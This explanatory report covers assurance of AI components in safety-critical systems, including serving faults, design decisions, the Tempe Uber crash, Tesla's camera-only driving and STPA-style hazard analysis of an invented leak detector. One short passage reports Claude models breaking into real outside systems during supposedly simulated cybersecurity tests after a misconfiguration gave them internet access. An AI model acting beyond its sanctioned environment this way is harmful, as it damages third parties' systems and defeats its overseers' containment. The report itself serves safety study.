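Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had tried changes on small groups of users first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the scores were too noisy. Invented figures show how noise can hide a fault like the first. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on the right server and 70% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average falls to 89.84%. That drop is far too small to notice in a test of 1,000 questions, which has a margin of error of about two points.

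User reports were also confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

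### The machines used for testing

Developers may test a model on different computers from the ones that will run it in use. A developer might test it at full precision, on a lightly loaded server, with debugging tools running, while the plant uses a 4-bit copy on a busy server. Such a test could have missed Anthropic's third fault, because the operation that failed on TPUs gave correct results when engineers ran the same code on ordinary processors.

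The test environment also has to keep the model's actions from affecting outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be simulated, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

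The operator or its cloud supplier controls the settings that changed the answers, and an assessor who looked only at the data and the training would miss them. This remains true if quantisation is classed as a design decision and Anthropic's faults as software errors. Compute affects little beyond speed and availability when a small classifier runs at full precision on healthy hardware, because rounding then matters only for scores close to the threshold.

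Outages do fit the view, and they call for a different kind of assessment. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. If the weld model is unavailable for a day, inspectors can examine the radiographs themselves, so the plant is delayed but still protected. A model that is always available but runs on a misconfigured server may pass cracked welds all day. Anthropic recorded its 2025 faults on its public status page under the heading *Model output quality* (2025), and it was still adding an affected model there 38 days after the first fault began. A monitor that checked only whether the service was responding would not have detected these faults.

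An assessor needs to know what the plant does when an outage stops the AI from answering, and how long the plant can wait. If the AI has to act in an emergency, its availability limits the safety claim. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, so it will fail about one demand in a thousand even if every answer it gives is correct. The failure rate is higher if the same event, such as a power cut, both creates the emergency and stops the server.

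To catch faults that change answers, engineers need to test the system on the hardware the plant will use, with the same precision, software versions and settings, and under a realistic load. They need to check it again after it passes, because a supplier can change any of these later. They can keep a set of radiographs with known scores, including some close to the threshold, and rerun them after every change and at regular intervals in between. If the software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, any difference from the stored scores means something in the system has changed. A new type of processor or software version may shift the scores slightly, and engineers then have to repeat the original tests before storing new scores.

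With a cloud service, the engineers also have to reach the faulty server. If one session in 125 goes to it, they need about 370 separate sessions for a 95% chance of reaching it. Sending 370 requests in a single session could miss it, because they may all go to the same server.

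## AI design strategy: decisions made before any model exists

Adelard does not define AI design strategy, but its tables list work such as dividing tasks between people and the AI, choosing a model's architecture and adding monitors. This work consists of six decisions. The table in this section shows one possible choice for each decision for the weld model, and a hazard which that choice creates.

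| Decision | One answer for the weld model | A hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI at all | Use it to score radiographs | Nobody can list in advance all the ways the model may fail |
| How much the AI may decide | It flags suspect welds, and nobody examines the rest | A cracked weld with a low score goes into service |
| Whether to build a model or adapt one | Fine-tune a pre-trained image model | The plant inherits faults from training that it did not supervise |
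| Which model type and sensors | A neural network that reads radiographs | Some cracks hardly show on a radiograph |
| What people do | One inspector reviews the flagged welds | The inspector gets used to agreeing with the model |
| Which safeguards surround the AI | A low threshold, so that doubtful welds are flagged | Inspectors start to ignore frequent false alarms |

Adelard observes that if someone could state the correct output for every input, conventional software could probably do the job. For example, an alarm that sounds at 320 °C needs no AI, but recognising cracks might, because nobody has written down a reliable rule for it. Adelard also considers it infeasible at present to make an AI component as reliable as conventional software. A plant may still be able to justify one if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

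The choice of sensor limits what training can achieve. A crack shows up on a radiograph mainly when it runs along the X-ray beam, because the beam then passes through less metal. A crack that lies across the beam may leave almost no trace, and a model cannot learn to find it however many labelled radiographs it is trained on. An ultrasonic scan might reveal such a crack.

Designers can also decide which way the system should err. Adelard gives the example of a face-recognition gate tuned to refuse entry when a match is uncertain. This works when one kind of error is clearly safer than the other. The choice is harder for a self-driving car, because braking for an obstacle that isn't there can also cause a crash.

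### How much the AI may decide

Adelard proposes four levels of autonomy. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information for operators to interpret | Finds the procedure for a faulty pump |
| Advice | Suggests actions, which an operator has to accept | Recommends replacing the pump |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within a set limit, subject to an operator's veto | Changes the pump's speed by up to 5% |
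| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several systems, with little oversight | Stops the pump and reroutes the coolant |

Problems at the lower levels usually persist at the higher ones. An assistant that only supplies information can still mislead operators by leaving out a critical warning, and an omission is harder to notice than a false statement. Advice is harder to check than information because operators may not be able to find out the reasons for it. They may trust the AI too much after a run of easy cases, or too little after repeated false alarms. Adelard recommends that researchers develop ways to assure systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

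A system's official level can understate what the AI decides. If a plant's inspectors examine only the welds a model flags, the model in effect decides that the other welds can go into service. The plant might still describe the model as advisory, but Adelard's definition of advice requires someone to review and accept the output, and nobody does that for the unflagged welds. An assessor can test for this by asking what happens if nobody responds to the AI's output. The AI is acting if its choice takes effect anyway, and advising if nothing happens.

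### Requirements, design and training

A requirement states what the system must achieve, for example that no weld with a crack longer than 3 mm goes into service. Design strategy determines how the system will achieve it, and training fits the weights of the model the designers chose.

Suppose a weld fails because of a crack that the plant missed. If the crack was only 2 mm long, the requirement was too weak. If it was longer but lay across the X-ray beam, the designers chose an unsuitable sensor. If it showed clearly on the radiograph and the model still gave it a low score, the cause is probably the data or the training. Retraining may help in this last case, but it would not have prevented the other two failures.

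Requirements and design overlap in Adelard's tables, where the requirements entry already includes a rough division of roles between people and the AI.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 being tested by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car was driving itself along a route that Uber had mapped, with one employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

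| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Alternating between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
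| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

With more training examples of people pushing bicycles at night, the software might have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout, instead of repeatedly changing its classification. It could then have predicted that she would cross, because it used the observed movement of continuously tracked pedestrians to predict their paths, even away from crossings. Better recognition alone might therefore have prevented this crash. But the NTSB regards classification as a challenge for any automated driving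 system, so the designers should have planned for wrong labels.

The software made wrong labels more dangerous by discarding an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. An object that moves 1.5 metres sideways in a second is clearly crossing the road, but its latest position alone doesn't show that it is moving. A better-trained classifier would have triggered this fault less often but would not have removed it. Uber later changed the software to keep the earlier positions even when the label changes.

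The software also predicted paths by assigning each object a likely goal, and the possible goals for pedestrians did not include crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Training the classifier on more images could not have added that goal. If a model had learned to predict paths from recordings of traffic, more recordings might have helped, so an earlier design choice can determine whether more data can fix a gap. Uber knew that people crossed in such places. Its course for operators simulated them with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing there.

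The one-second delay was a response to false alarms. When hard braking seemed necessary to avoid a collision, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it did not warn the operator during that second. Better recognition would have made the delay less necessary, but someone would still have had to remove it.

Removing only the delay would have made little difference, because another rule allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer do that within Uber's limits on how hard it could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 m/s³). Based on a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had immediately started braking as hard as both limits allowed, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, or about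 23 mph with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed (20 m/s³). Both estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly. More training for Uber's models would not have switched Volvo's system back on. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should take priority, so the technical obstacles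 could be overcome.

That left the operator. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

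Better training for the AI could even have made the operator less attentive, since people tend to monitor automation less carefully when it rarely fails. Adelard argues that human oversight protects people only if the overseer can tell that something is wrong and has time to reach a safe state.

When Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version combined several changes, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

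### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar too

Uber's car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla, by contrast, began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now uses only cameras for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Just Auto. Despite its name, FSD requires the driver to stay ready to take over.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying at the time that cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information. He also argued that since people drive with eyes and a brain, cameras and a neural network should be the way to a general solution. An AI-generated Chinese article, 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), attributes to him the further argument that conflicting signals from different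 sensors are riskier than relying on a single type.

Critics answer that radar still works in the glare, fog and dust that can blind a camera. Lidar also copes with glare, but dense fog weakens it because it uses light. Jalopnik also asks why a car should be limited to human senses when better ones are available. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a 快科技 article relaying Electrek's reporting, says that Tesla engineers warned Musk about rain and sunlight. It adds that he privately accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but thought no available radar was good enough. If so, the disagreement is partly about the quality of the radar on sale in 2021, and better radar could change the answer.

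Musk's point about conflicting signals has some force, because the benefit of a second sensor depends on how the designers combine it with the first. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 20% of stopped cars and a radar misses 10%, and that they give false alarms on 1% and 3% of clear stretches of road. If their errors are unrelated, the results are:

| When the car brakes | Stopped cars missed | Clear stretches with a false alarm |
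|---|---|---|
| When the camera detects an obstacle | 20% | 1% |
| When either sensor detects one | 2% | 4% |
| Only when both detect one | 28% | 0.03% |

A car that brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle misses more obstacles than a car with only a camera. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses far fewer, but it brakes unnecessarily four times as often. Designers could also have the car slow down gently while the sensors disagree.

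The Tempe crash supports both sides to some extent. Radar and lidar detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, while she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before. The extra sensors detected her early in the dark, but the rest of the design did not make good use of that warning. The comparison is weak evidence about today's cameras, which may perform much better at night than a 2018 recording suggests.

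Tesla's crash statistics don't settle the question either. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that Teslas using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles for each collision that set off an airbag, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking. Those figures compare supervised automation with manual driving, not cameras with a combination of sensors, and an average over all conditions could hide poor results in fog.

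More training data could help Tesla only up to a point. If glare has hidden a stopped car from the camera, a model can't recover the car from the image, but it can learn to recognise a poor image, slow down and warn the driver. Tesla introduced a system to detect such conditions as part of its move to cameras alone.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating that detection system. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall, on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and focuses on whether the system detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The regulator has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and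 was examining six more in March. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA demanded more information from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). According to 快科技, the request covers an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" and a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. The document's title is suggestive, but it isn't evidence of what Tesla knew until its contents are public. NHTSA closed a separate inquiry the same day because it had found little hazard, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports. The visibility inquiry was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years,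 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, and 试驾备忘录 treated it as open on 5 December.

Even a timely warning helps only if the driver is alert. Digital Trends describes a Tesla that hit a parked police car on a closed Californian motorway in October 2026. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active.

### Recording design decisions

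A sceptic might say that decisions like these are too vague to assure. A tester can measure a model's accuracy, but there is no pass mark for "use cameras alone" or "keep a person in charge". Early plans also change, and a team can easily invent good reasons for a choice after making it.

Developers can still record each decision when they make it, with the reason, the alternatives they rejected and the hazards it creates. Three of Uber's decisions might have looked like this:

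| Decision | Reason | Alternative | Hazard | Remaining protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Change the radar frequency and set priorities | The car may not brake for a pedestrian | Uber's own braking and the operator |
| Delay hard braking for one second | False alarms | Brake at once, even if only to soften the impact | The car brakes too late | The operator |
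| Use one operator | Simpler note-taking and more cars on the road | Keep two | Nobody notices that the operator is distracted | Occasional checks of video |

Each decision had an understandable reason. But a reviewer who read the entries together would have seen that the first two decisions made the car depend more on the operator, and that the third made the operator less reliable.

Recording a decision also makes it specific enough for engineers to check. Relying on the operator assumes that the operator is watching the road, and Uber could have tested this with the cameras inside its cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked the videos and usually only after someone had reported a problem. These violations were enough to cast doubt on the assumption before the crash.

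Written reasons don't guarantee careful thought. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can become a paper exercise. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted this failing. Dating each entry makes it harder to invent reasons afterwards. Developers also need to reopen an entry when something it relies on changes. If Uber had justified its braking delay when each car carried two people, it would have had to justify the delay again when it cut that to one.

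## Putting upstream activities into a system model, with a worked example

The record of a data set, a training run or a design decision shows what one team did. Hazards can also arise between teams, for example when a supplier changes a setting that a designer relies on. A system model describes all the teams and how they affect one another, so an analyst can look for these hazards.

Adelard doesn't explain in detail how to build such a model, but it does suggest four phases of work.

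| Phase | What the analysts do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide where the system ends, and look up known problems with similar systems | One or more boundaries to work within |
| Modelling | Describe the system from several viewpoints, such as its architecture, its supply chain, the operators' tasks and the lines of control | Documented models |
| Hazard identification | Use prompts to challenge the assumptions, interactions and information flows in each model | Hazards, causes and possible safeguards |
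| Acceptance and monitoring | Judge the remaining risks and decide what should trigger a new analysis | A plan for reviewing the analysis |

Adelard allows analysts to draw the boundary around the technology alone, but considers that choice limited. The invented example below starts with a narrow boundary and then widens it.

### A leak detector in operation

Suppose a nuclear plant has forty fixed cameras in a hall of pumps and hot pipes. Each camera sends an image once a minute to a rented server, where a neural network (the classifier) scores it from 0 to 1 for signs of a leak. If three images in a row from the same camera score above 0.7, the control room receives an alert with the latest image. An operator then decides whether to send an inspector or close a valve. The hall also has a gauge that measures water collecting in the floor drain.

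The plant is concerned about two hazards. One is an unnoticed leak, in which water escapes and nobody in the control room knows. The other is a needless entry, in which an inspector goes into a radiation area to look for a leak that doesn't exist.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the causes of such hazards. The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers (the people, organisations or machines that make decisions) and the processes they control. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller also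 has a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls. For example, an operator might believe that there is no leak if there has been no alert.

For every control action, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller does not take the action when it is necessary.
- The controller takes the action when it is harmful, or takes it incorrectly.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
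- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they look for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe action. Typical causes are a mistaken belief, missing feedback, a poor decision rule or a broken part.

A model of the leak detector in operation needs only one human controller, the operator, who gets feedback from the alerts and the drain gauge and can send an inspector or close a valve. Even this small model helps identify possible failures. The operator might fail to send an inspector because a lens has fogged up, the server is down or the alert is lost among others. The operator might close the valve too late because the inspector takes twenty minutes to reach the hall. After the cameras have found every leak for months, the operator might also stop looking at the drain gauge. The plant can respond by cleaning the lenses, adding a warning for when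 images stop arriving, and requiring a gauge check on every shift.

For the classifier's own mistakes, the analysts can write little more than "low score for an image of a leak". The obvious safeguard is to test the classifier on images with known answers.

### Which upstream activities to include

Two questions can settle most decisions about the boundary. This test is a new proposal, not taken from Adelard or any standard.

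1. Could a plausible change in the activity cause a hazard, or make one more likely or harder to notice?
2. Can anyone in the system influence the activity or observe it?

If a plausible change to an upstream activity could affect a hazard, and someone can influence or observe the activity, the analysts should add the people who carry it out as controllers, with their actions and feedback. If a change could affect a hazard but nobody can influence or observe the activity, the analysts should record it as an assumption at the edge of the model and note what would protect the plant if the assumption were wrong. If no plausible change could affect a hazard, they can leave the activity out and give the reason in a sentence.

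| Activity | Could a plausible change affect a hazard? | Who can influence or observe it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | Yes, a poor rule could teach the classifier to ignore some leaks | The data team | Include |
| Fine-tuning the classifier | Yes, the choice of loss could favour few false alarms over few missed leaks | The training team | Include |
| Running the classifier | Yes, a busy server could delay alerts | The compute supplier, and the plant through its contract | Include |
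| Setting the threshold and placing the cameras | Yes, part of the hall could be out of view | The design authority | Include |
| Original training of the downloaded network | Yes, the classifier could inherit faults | Nobody in the system | Record as an assumption, with the drain gauge as partial protection |
| Making the server's processors | Yes, a defect could corrupt scores | The compute supplier, through hardware checks | Cover under the compute supplier |
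| Planning the labellers' holidays | No credible route to a hazard | The data team | Leave out |

The second question comes partly from Rismani and colleagues, who choose a boundary according to what designers can control, how much information the analyst has and what the analysis is for. Strictly applying the control condition would exclude the downloaded network's original training, although faults in that training could still cause a missed leak. Recording the training as an assumption keeps that danger in the analysis.

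"Plausible" leaves room for judgement. An analyst should be able to describe the route from the change to the hazard in a few sentences, ideally with a similar case from elsewhere. By that standard, a change in how the server handles images belongs in the model, because Anthropic's faults in 2025 showed that server changes can degrade a service without stopping it.

The analysts also have to choose a level of detail. Splitting an activity makes sense only if different people control its parts or the parts need different safeguards. If plant staff take the images and a contractor labels them, those are two activities. Splitting training into forty settings adds little if one engineer chooses them all and the same test would reveal a bad choice.

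The analysts can use the same reasoning to decide how far back to trace. The labels depend on a labelling rule, and the rule depends on the leak specialists who wrote it. The specialists' knowledge depends on how they learned their trade, but whatever caused a gap in that knowledge, the plant would respond by having another specialist check the rule. The analysts can therefore stop at the specialists.

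### Adding the four groups

The larger model has four more controllers. The data team collects and labels images, and the training team fits the classifier to them. The compute supplier runs the server. The design authority, the plant group responsible for the overall design, chooses the camera positions, the threshold and the rule about three images in a row. The table lists some of the problems that analysts could find by examining these groups' actions and the feedback between them.

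| Who | What goes wrong | Type of problem | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | Labels dried deposits as "no leak" | Incorrect action | Unnoticed leak |
| Data team | Collects no images at night, when half the lights are off | Missing action | Unnoticed leak at night |
| Training team | Picks the version with the fewest false alarms, although it misses faint sprays | Incorrect action | Unnoticed leak |
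| Training team | Installs a retrained classifier before anyone has checked the new labels | Action too early | Unnoticed leak or needless entry |
| Compute supplier | Analyses images too seldom when the server is busy | Action too late | Leak unnoticed for longer |
| Design authority | Keeps the old threshold after the plant installs new cameras | Missing action | Unnoticed leak or needless entry |
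| Inspectors to data team | Do not report leaks that the cameras missed | Missing feedback | The classifier goes on missing similar leaks |
| Compute supplier to design authority | Does not report changes to the server | Missing feedback | Nobody corrects the delay |
| Training team to operators | Does not explain which leaks the classifier detects poorly | Missing feedback | Operators take the lack of an alert as proof that there is no leak |

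**From a label to a missed leak.** In many reactors, the coolant contains boric acid. When coolant drips slowly onto a hot surface, the water evaporates and leaves a white crust. Suppose the data team labels an image "leak" only if water is visible. Of 400 images taken at real leaks, 40 show only a crust, so the team labels them "no leak". The training team then fits the classifier to these labels and tests it on images labelled under the same rule.

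A classifier that recognises every pool and spray but misses every crust matches all the labels, so it scores 100% on the test but detects only 360 of the 400 leaks. Later, a slow leak starts on a hot pipe. The classifier gives the crust a low score, so the operator receives no alert. The drain gauge doesn't detect the leak either, because the water evaporates before it reaches the drain.

Inspectors do notice crusts on their rounds, and they report them to the maintenance department. If they also sent these reports to the data team, someone could compare them with the labels and correct the rule. An analyst who had modelled only the system in operation would probably have asked for a test of the classifier and accepted the perfect score.

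The design authority requires three high scores in a row because a passing wisp of steam can raise a single score. Suppose a pipe leaks intermittently, so that each image has a 50% chance of showing the spray. On average, it takes 14 images (2 + 4 + 8) to get three in a row that show it. At one image a minute, the operator receives an alert after about 14 minutes.

One day the server is busy, and the supplier's software starts to analyse only every tenth image from each camera. The average wait rises to about 140 minutes. If the design authority had required only one high score, the same slowdown would have raised the average wait from 2 minutes to 20. The supplier's action and the design authority's rule combine to cause the long delay, and neither group knows what the other has done. The classifier is scoring correctly and the server is still responding, so neither component looks faulty.

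Analysts with the smaller model might have thought of this delay, since they too would consider whether an alert could come too late. But their diagram would not include the people who can prevent the delay. Analysts with the larger model can recommend that the supplier report any change in the image rate and that the design authority set a limit in minutes as well as in images.

Some of the most valuable safeguards still came from the smaller model. If a pipe bursts, the drain gauge can reveal the leak no matter which upstream mistake prevented an alert. The larger model is most useful for leaks that the remaining safeguards don't cover, and for showing when a good test score is misleading.

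### STPA on real development projects

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three real types of AI system. One was a model being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies before they suspect it. The researchers analysed each stage separately and found nine unsafe control actions in data collection, twelve in model development and twelve in clinical use, so 21 of the 33 were upstream. The exact share means little because it depends on how finely an analyst divides the actions, but analysing clinical use alone would have missed a large part of the list.

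One hazard they found in data collection resembles the problem with the crusts. The training data might include measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Those measurements would give the model a shortcut, making it of little use as an early warning. The hospital was running the model for research, and doctors were not yet using its warnings, so the study shows how harm could occur but not how often it does.

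The researchers also drew two diagrams of clinical use, one with doctors above the warning system in the hierarchy of control because they may ignore the warning, and one with doctors below it because the hospital requires them to act on the warning. Similarly, the leak detector would move above the operator if the plant required an inspection after every alert, even though the software would be the same.

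Most earlier studies left development out of their models. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers and listed only two that modelled development as well as operation. They propose an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training and evaluation, and covers the layers inside a neural network. They tried it on an emergency braking system for cars that uses reinforcement learning. The unsafe actions they found included a developer leaving a secondary goal out of the reward or choosing the wrong hyperparameters.

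Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA as partial, but rate the time and cost of DeepSTPA as high. They based these ratings on their own comparison with other researchers' diagram of a braking system in operation. The comparison shows that analysts can describe development in the same terms as operation. It doesn't show that the extra findings justify the extra work, because a diagram with more control actions will almost always yield more unsafe ones.

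*Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes how the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises on space programmes, used STPA on an office tool. The tool searches managers' weekly reports for problems that could affect several customers. One language model picks out negative passages. Another compares them across customers, and a person reviews any that are at least 65% similar.

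One hazard they identified was that managers might leave bad news out of their reports. Testing the language models would not reveal this, because the models would never receive the omitted news. The corporation can reduce the hazard by giving managers guidance on reporting problems, then tracking how many negative items come in and from whom. In all, Crombie and Byrne identified 13 control structures, 69 loss scenarios linked to unsafe control actions and 86 other loss scenarios. They proposed more than 100 mitigations, many of which concerned planning, staffing and peer review.

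### Three other methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a process step by step and lists how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply it to eleven steps of machine learning, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. They work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

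Analysts score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores. In the leak example, a server crash might score 7 × 5 × 1 = 35, with a 1 for detection because everyone notices it at once. Mislabelled crusts might be just as severe and common but very hard to detect, and so score 7 × 5 × 9 = 315. Multiplying the scores therefore draws attention to upstream faults that give no sign.

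Schmitt and colleagues supply a template with failures and remedies already filled in, which a supplier could use, with care, as a starting point. For the failure of choosing an unsuitable algorithm, the suggested remedy is to optimise the hyperparameters, which would not correct the choice. Compute appears mainly as infrastructure for deployment, so a team that relied on the template could overlook hardware errors during training. Schmitt and colleagues also say they have not yet demonstrated the method's benefits on an example project.

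Guideword methods come from the chemical industry, where engineers doing a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) apply prompts such as "no", "less" and "part of" to each part of a process. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues adapt these prompts to machine learning. "Less" now means a smaller amount of data instead of too little liquid, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. They also add new prompts, including "wrong" and "perturbed", the second of which covers interference by an attacker.

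An analyst could apply these words to the flow of labels from the data team to the training team. "No" could mean that one camera's images have no labels, and "perturbed" could mean that someone has tampered with the labels. "Part of" could mean that the labelling rule covers only some kinds of leak, which leads directly to the problem with the crusts.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is designed for dangers that build up through ordinary variation in people's work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside STPA because such dangers can arise without any distinct failure of control. Analysts describe the functions that a system depends on, link each one's output to the functions that need it, and trace how normal variation passes along the links. For example, labellers in a hurry may skip doubtful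 images, which leaves the training team with fewer difficult examples. The classifier then becomes slightly worse at detecting faint leaks, while operators who have had a quiet year check the gauge a little later in each shift. As a result, a faint leak can last much longer even though nobody has broken a rule.

An analyst can include compute in such a model as a background function, which supplies other functions but is not itself examined for variation. This keeps the model small and is reasonable when the compute service is steady. It would be a mistake in the leak detector's model, because the supplier's image rate varies.

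The four methods would lead analysts to the skipped images in different ways.

| Method | How analysts might find the problem | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | By considering whether the supplier could act too late, and who would know | Influence that is neither control nor feedback, such as pressure from colleagues |
| FMEA | By listing slow analysis as a failure of the deployment step | The effect of combining it with the rule about three images |
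| Guidewords | By applying "less" to the flow of images | Causes that none of the chosen words bring to mind |
| FRAM | By following changes in the server's workload through to the alert | Variation in anything they treat as background |

For the leak detector, STPA is probably the best place to start, because both missed leaks depended on information that one group had and another lacked. Guidewords can then help analysts examine the flows between the groups. FMEA suits a supplier that wants to check its own work in detail.

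### Keeping the model to a manageable size

The Aerospace Corporation's study produced 155 loss scenarios for a tool that reads weekly reports, which could discourage a plant from trying this kind of analysis. Each new team or supplier adds more actions to analyse, so a plant could spend months on a diagram that nobody reads in full.

Rismani and colleagues recommend starting with three or four controllers and controlled processes, and four or five control actions. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, so five actions give analysts 20 possibilities to consider, and each additional action adds four. The number of pairs of actions grows faster, from 10 with five actions to 78 with thirteen. Analysts can limit this work by examining only pairs in which both actions affect the same quantity. For instance, the supplier's image rate and the design authority's rule both affect the time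 until an alert.

Qi and colleagues' work on guidewords also includes a rule for when to stop the analysis. They analyse the whole system first, then the development process, and finally the inside of the neural network. They can skip the last level if they have found and mitigated every hazard at the levels above. This rule relies on their assumption that safeguards are easier to put in place at the higher levels.

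Analysts at a plant can apply a similar rule to upstream activities. If the drain gauge reliably reveals large leaks, they don't need to trace every reason why the cameras might miss one. But they have to check which leaks the gauge can detect. If they had written only "leaks: covered by drain gauge", they would have stopped looking before they found the crusts, because a leak that evaporates leaves no water in the drain.

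### When analysts disagree

Two competent analysts can draw different diagrams of the same system. Carlucci and colleagues expect this and argue that the methods are meant to make analysts' judgements auditable, not to eliminate them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result. Their lead author carried out the analyses, with help from experts and comments from co-authors, so the study doesn't show how much the results would have differed with another analyst.

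They suggest having several people, preferably with different backgrounds, do the analysis and compare their lists. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough idea of how many scenarios they have all missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 loss scenarios for the leak detector, another finds 24, and 16 are on both lists. The second analyst found 16 of the first analyst's 20, or 80%. If the second analyst also found 80% of all the scenarios, the total is about 30. Together the analysts listed 28, so they missed about two.

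If the lists shared only eight scenarios, the same calculation would give a total of 60, with 24 still to find. Both estimates are probably too low, because both analysts tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones. A small overlap is therefore a good reason to bring in a third analyst, perhaps an inspector who has seen a slow leak.

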